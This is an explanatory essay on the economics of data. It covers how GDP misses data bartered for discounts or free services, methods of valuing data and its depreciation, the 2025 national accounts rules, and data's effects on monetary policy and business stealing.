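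AI can produce new ideas, but that doesn't mean transaction data can sustain growth, because records of what people bought don't help prove theorems. Mathematics also has fewer bottlenecks than most research, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, whereas a new drug has to go through years of trials.

Driving records are better evidence that transaction data can lead to ideas, since they are a by-product of using cars and help create driving software. But once the software drives almost perfectly, more records of the same kind will add little. To sustain growth, transaction data would have to keep leading to ideas, and the proofs don't show whether they can.

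It is also unclear how much of AI's progress comes from data. Better algorithms have contributed substantially too. In the survey's terms, better algorithms are progress in data technology, which would raise A in Nordhaus's formula or in Abis and Veldkamp's without changing the amount of data. Jones and Tonetti expect firms to develop algorithms that make better use of data as data become more plentiful, so the two contributions are hard to separate. Still, attributing all of AI's progress to data would overstate the benefit of collecting more of it.

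Veldkamp and Chung end by accepting that data represent ideas, help firms forecast, and are an input to knowledge. They recommend each view for a different purpose. Treating data as ideas lets economists use existing theories of ownership. Treating them as information connects them to risk and decisions under uncertainty. Treating them as an input helps with measurement, because economists can often see how many skilled workers a firm employs even when they can't see its data.

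## GDP, business cycles and welfare when customers pay with data

GDP measures what an economy produces, mostly by adding up what people pay for it in money. It therefore undercounts output when customers pay partly or entirely with data, an exchange called data barter. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2022), in *Data and Markets*, give the example of Whole Foods, where customers who link their purchases to their Amazon Prime accounts get 5 or 10% off. If a customer pays $95 for $100 of groceries, GDP records $95, and the other $5 was paid in data. The user of a free weather app pays only in data, and GDP counts the app as worth nothing to that user.

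Farboodi and Veldkamp argue that almost every sale involves some barter. Each sale brings the firm useful data, so a firm that competes for customers should charge slightly less than it otherwise would. If the data are valuable enough, the firm may do best to give its goods away.

A new argument for tariffs, Veldkamp and Chung note, is that they compensate a country for data its customers give to foreign firms for free. The argument is weaker if those firms already barter for the data by charging lower prices.

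### What GDP leaves out

*The Missing Value of Data* (Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp, 2026) gives the example of a shop that swaps $1 of food for a customer's data, also worth $1. If the customer paid $1 for the food and the shop paid $1 for the data, GDP would rise by $2, because the food is consumption and the data are an investment. Since no money changes hands, GDP doesn't rise at all.

GDP therefore misses the value of the data twice. If the shop had enough market power to take the data without giving a discount, the price of the food would be right and GDP would miss only the $1 of investment.

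Farboodi and Veldkamp count data only once in GDP, treating them as a business input like a baker's flour. GDP doesn't count flour separately because the price of the bread already includes it. But data in their model stay useful for years instead of being used up like flour, so it seems more consistent to count data as an investment too.

### Three ways to value data

To correct GDP, economists need to know what the data are worth. Veldkamp and Chung suggest three approaches:

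- **The firm's value.** Economists can fit a model to figures for real firms and calculate how much more a firm is worth with its data than without.
- **Data prices.** A firm should keep buying data until the next record is worth no more than it costs. The price therefore reveals the value of the last record, but the first ones may have been worth far more.
- **Data workers' wages.** What a firm pays people to work with its data gives some idea of how much it values the data, as in Abis and Veldkamp's study of investment managers.

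Bhutani and colleagues compared two measures of data, data workers and forecast accuracy. Firms with better forecasts earned higher profits. Firms in industries with more data workers also made better forecasts, but they did not earn higher profits. This is only weak evidence for measuring data by forecast accuracy, because the study used industry averages for data workers rather than each firm's own staff.

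Other researchers value the free service instead of the data. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used choice experiments to estimate that counting Facebook's benefits to its users would add 0.05–0.11 percentage points a year to US growth. In *Data and Markets*, Farboodi and Veldkamp object that surveys of this kind can miss the payment users make in data. Someone who gets $1,000 of benefit from Facebook, but values the lost privacy at $995, would give it up for $5. The survey would value a $1,000 service at $5. However, the $995 measures the user's loss, and the data could be worth much more or less than that to Facebook.

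### How fast data lose value

Old data become less useful as conditions change. In the forecasting model, the share of its knowledge that a firm loses each year, before it adds new data, is:

1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω)

As before, ρ measures the persistence of the variable being forecast, and Ω is the firm's stock of knowledge. Here σ² is the variance of shocks to θ, the part of the best technique that firms can learn about, not the variance of the unpredictable shock in the quality formula. For the US, Farboodi and Veldkamp set ρ at 0.98 and σ² at 0.0026.

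| Stock of knowledge (Ω) | Forecast variance (1/Ω) | Typical miss | Knowledge lost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 14% | 8% |
| 200 | 0.005 | 7% | 32% |

The firm with better forecasts loses more because a year's shocks add the same 0.0026 to both firms' forecast variance, which is small compared with 0.02 but more than half of 0.005. In this formula, how fast data lose value depends on the size of the shocks and the firm's existing knowledge, as well as on persistence. Veldkamp and Chung's survey attributes it to persistence alone, so that mailing addresses last longer than records of fashion.

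Accountants instead depreciate data at a fixed rate. Farboodi and Veldkamp give this rate as about 30% a year in one passage and 6.6% in another, and use 6.6% to test how much the rate matters. At that rate, their estimate of the value of a year's new data is about 50% lower than under their own formula. Slower depreciation lowers the estimate because they infer how much firms know each year from forecast errors. If old data last longer, firms must have needed less new data to reach that level of knowledge.

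### What official statistics will count

The 2008 edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for calculating GDP, treats data inconsistently. If a firm buys a database, the full price counts, including the value of the data. If the firm builds one, the cost of formatting the data counts, but the cost of acquiring them does not.

The 2025 edition counts data that a firm produces for its own use as an investment if they are digital and the firm uses them for more than a year. The United Nations has set 2029–2030 as the target for countries to adopt this edition.

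This will correct only part of the problem. Santiago Calderón (2026) explains in *Toward Economics Statistics On* that the new rules value a firm's own data at what they cost to produce. Sales records count only if the firm deliberately stores or organises them for some other use. A retailer's records could therefore be worth millions but enter GDP at the much smaller cost of keeping them. The rules also do not adjust the prices of goods, so GDP will still exclude the discounts customers receive for their data.

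Santiago Calderón works at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP. He estimates how much of their time people in each occupation spend producing lasting data, such as 90% for data entry keyers, 60% for database administrators and 30% for accountants. He then multiplies these shares by pay and adds other costs. By this estimate, US investment in data rose from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion, or about 3% of GDP, in 2024.

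Counting data investment would have raised average US growth between 2002 and 2024 by only 0.07 percentage points a year, because data investment was already large in 2002. It would also change the apparent sources of growth. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S* (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026) finds that the contribution of IT-related capital rises by about a third. According to BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset*, productivity growth falls slightly because some of what looked like better use of existing inputs was investment in data.

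### Is US GDP 3–6% too low?

Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate that true US GDP was 3–6% higher than reported in each year between 2003 and 2018. This gap roughly doubled over the period, which implies that GDP grew about 0.2 percentage points a year faster than reported.

Farboodi and Veldkamp used three main series: the errors in listed firms' sales forecasts, the US capital stock, and inflation. The forecast errors show how much firms know. They then chose the model's remaining settings to match US GDP, an official estimate of data investment in 2003, and evidence on how much firms cut investment when they are more uncertain. They valued a year's new data by calculating how much firms would lose if it disappeared.

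The 3–6% is value that GDP leaves out. The same model estimates that GDP in 2018 would have been 22% lower with no data and 12% higher with infinite data. Those figures measure the effect of data on production, which GDP already largely includes.

One of the inputs appears to contain an error. Farboodi and Veldkamp cite a BEA estimate that firms invested $72 billion in their own data in 2003, and call this 0.25% of GDP. US GDP that year was about $11.5 trillion, so the correct share is about 0.6%. The $72 billion is in the BEA presentation they cite, Santiago Calderón and Rassier's *Valuing Stocks and Flows of Data Assets for the U.S. Business Sector* (2022), but the 0.25% is not. They may have divided by the wrong year's GDP, since $72 billion is 0.25% of about $29 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy in 2024.

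They also match the $72 billion to the benefit that new data bring in a single year. Since the $72 billion is an investment in data that last several years, the total value of the new data would be a more natural match. In their model, that total was about ten times the single-year benefit in 2003. Both problems mainly affect the early results, since Farboodi and Veldkamp find that this input hardly matters after the first five years. The BEA has also revised its figures upwards, and a later paper, *Valuing the U.S. Data Economy Using Machine Learning and Online Job Postings*, puts investment at $84 billion in 2002 and $186 billion in 2021.

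The response of investment to uncertainty matters more for the later results. Farboodi and Veldkamp assume that a one-percentage-point rise in uncertainty cuts investment by 7.5%. That figure comes from a survey that asked New Zealand firms about their uncertainty over the whole economy. Firms might react differently to uncertainty about their own sales, and US firms might react differently from New Zealand ones.

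Bhutani and colleagues estimate a much lower figure, about 1.5% of GDP, although Veldkamp co-wrote both papers and both use listed firms' sales forecasts. Bhutani and colleagues also count data twice in their 1.5%, so the gap is even wider than it looks.

| | Farboodi and Veldkamp | Bhutani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GDP missed | 3–6% | About 1.5% |
| Times the data count | Once | Twice |
| Implied value of a year's new data | 3–6% of GDP | About 0.75% of GDP |
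| Trend | Roughly doubled, 2003–2018 | Mostly stable over two decades |

Depreciation probably explains much of the difference. Farboodi and Veldkamp take ρ and σ² from US productivity figures, assuming that the best technique changes as technology does. Bhutani and colleagues estimate them from firms' revenues, which are much less predictable. Their estimates imply that a typical firm's private data lose about three-quarters of their precision each year, so a year's new data bring fewer future benefits. Revenues seem the better guide to how fast data about customers depreciate, because customers' tastes can change faster than technology.

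Both estimates also apply results from listed firms to the whole economy. This matters a lot, because Bhutani and colleagues show that if only the firms in their sample had valuable data, GDP would be understated by just 0.1%.

The lower estimate is also doubtful, because firms would be unlikely to spend 3% of GDP producing data worth only 0.75%. Santiago Calderón's 3% figure includes government and records that firms keep for purposes other than forecasting, which may explain some of the gap. But the gap also suggests that estimates based on forecast errors leave out part of the value of data.

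### Data and monetary policy

When a central bank cuts interest rates, people and firms spend more. If firms are slow to raise prices, they meet the extra demand by producing more. If they raise prices quickly, more of the effect goes into inflation and less into output and jobs.

Veldkamp and Chung cite research by Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Oleksandr Talavera, who found that online shops change prices about every three weeks and regular shops every four to five months. The growth of online shopping could therefore weaken monetary policy, and Christian Glocker and Philipp Piribauer found evidence that it does. Frequent price changes alone don't establish this, because an algorithm may change prices in response to a rival running out of stock but not to a change in interest rates.

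Some forecasting methods could instead strengthen monetary policy. With thousands of possible predictors, a firm can easily mistake chance patterns for real ones. Shrinkage methods reduce this risk by giving less weight to new observations. Ian Martin and Stefan Nagel showed that investors who use such methods make systematic errors in pricing shares. Veldkamp and Chung suggest that firms might make similar errors in pricing goods, and so react too little to a change in policy. Prices would then adjust more slowly, and policy would have more effect on output. This is only a suggestion so far, whereas there is some evidence that online sales weaken policy.

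### When uncertainty rises

Uncertainty can rise because the world becomes more volatile or because firms' data become less relevant. Veldkamp and Chung argue that volatility makes data more valuable, since there is more to predict, while a loss of relevance makes data less valuable. The share prices of data-rich firms could therefore rise or fall when uncertainty rises.

Volatility also makes old data lose value faster. If σ² doubled in the earlier example, the firm with an Ω of 50 would lose 18% of its knowledge a year instead of 8%. Any gains from volatility may therefore go only to firms that keep collecting data.

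Bhutani and colleagues find both effects in recent recessions. They estimate that the value of new data rose in the 2008 financial crisis, when conditions became harder to predict but firms' forecasts improved slightly, and fell in 2020, when forecasts became much worse. They conclude that the pandemic made historical data less useful. The evidence for 2020 is weak because they use forecasts that firms made in the first quarter of their financial year. Most firms would have made their 2020 forecasts before the lockdowns began, so the errors mostly reflect an event that few of them saw coming, and don't measure how useful the old data were once firms knew about the pandemic.

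### Firms with better data

In *Data, Business Cycles, and the Cyclical Effectiveness of Monetary Policy*, Groh and Pfäuti (2023) model how firms with better data respond to economic shocks. Better data make a firm more productive and less risky, so investors charge it less for capital.

Suppose investors charge every firm 2% interest plus a risk premium. The premium is 2% for a firm with good data and 6% for a firm with poor data. If the central bank cuts the interest rate by one percentage point, the first firm's cost of capital falls by a quarter, from 4% to 3%, while the second firm's falls by only an eighth, from 8% to 7%. The firm with better data therefore increases its investment by more.

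A firm with better data reacts less to a change in productivity across the economy. If every firm's productivity rises by 1, a firm that starts at 10 gains 10%, while one that starts at 5 gains 20%. In a recession caused by falling productivity, firms with better data shrink less and gain market share. Since these firms also respond more to interest rates, their larger share makes monetary policy more effective in recessions.

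A strong data feedback loop can reverse this. Firms with better data are larger, so a rise in productivity leads them to produce much more, which brings them more data and further investment. These firms then react more than others to changes in productivity and lose market share in recessions.

Bhutani and colleagues' results suggest that the loop is weak, at least among listed firms over a single year. A 1% rise in a firm's gross profit goes with a 0.43% fall in its squared forecast error the following year, but a 1% fall in that error goes with only a 0.011% rise in gross profit. Together, these estimates imply that the original 1% rise leads to a further rise of about 0.005%. The true effect is probably larger, because one year's error is a noisy measure of how much a firm knows, but it would have to be many times larger to matter much. The loop could also be stronger for young firms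 than for listed ones.

### When data help firms but not the economy

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's basic model, the economy's long-run outcome is efficient, meaning that a well-informed planner could not improve on it. Customers pay for the goods a firm makes, and other firms pay for the data it sells, so the firm takes account of all the benefits of producing more. This result depends on the model leaving out privacy costs, market power and the risk that a firm loses its business to a rival that buys its data, which firms fear in Jones and Tonetti's model.

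Business stealing changes the result. A shoe company might use data to aim adverts at a rival's customers, and gain sales that the rival loses. Veldkamp and Chung represent this by adding a term to the quality formula, where Â is a constant:

Quality = Â − the firm's own squared miss + the average squared miss of all firms

Suppose that Â is 10 and every firm's squared miss is 4, so quality is 10. If one small firm cuts its squared miss to 1, its quality rises to 13. If every firm does the same, each gains 3 from its own forecasts and loses 3 to its rivals, and quality is 10 again. (The 2026 paper prints a minus sign before the last term, which would mean that firms benefit when rivals forecast better, but its text describes a loss.)

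Each firm still has a reason to collect data, because it is too small to affect the average and ignores the harm to others. Firms therefore invest too much and produce too much data. Farboodi and Veldkamp also allow for partial business stealing. If rivals lose half of what a firm gains, each firm in the example ends up 1.5 better off. Advertising is probably a case of partial business stealing, since some adverts tell people about products they are glad to find. Nobody has measured how much of firms' use of data is business stealing.

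This also makes it harder to estimate data's value to the economy. Bhutani and colleagues argue that their method partly accounts for business stealing, because one firm's gains would offset another's losses within their sample. But their main estimate compares firms after removing changes that affect all of them in a given year. In the example, it would attribute a gain of 3 to better forecasts but leave out the loss of 3 that every firm suffers, so data would appear valuable even though the economy gained nothing.
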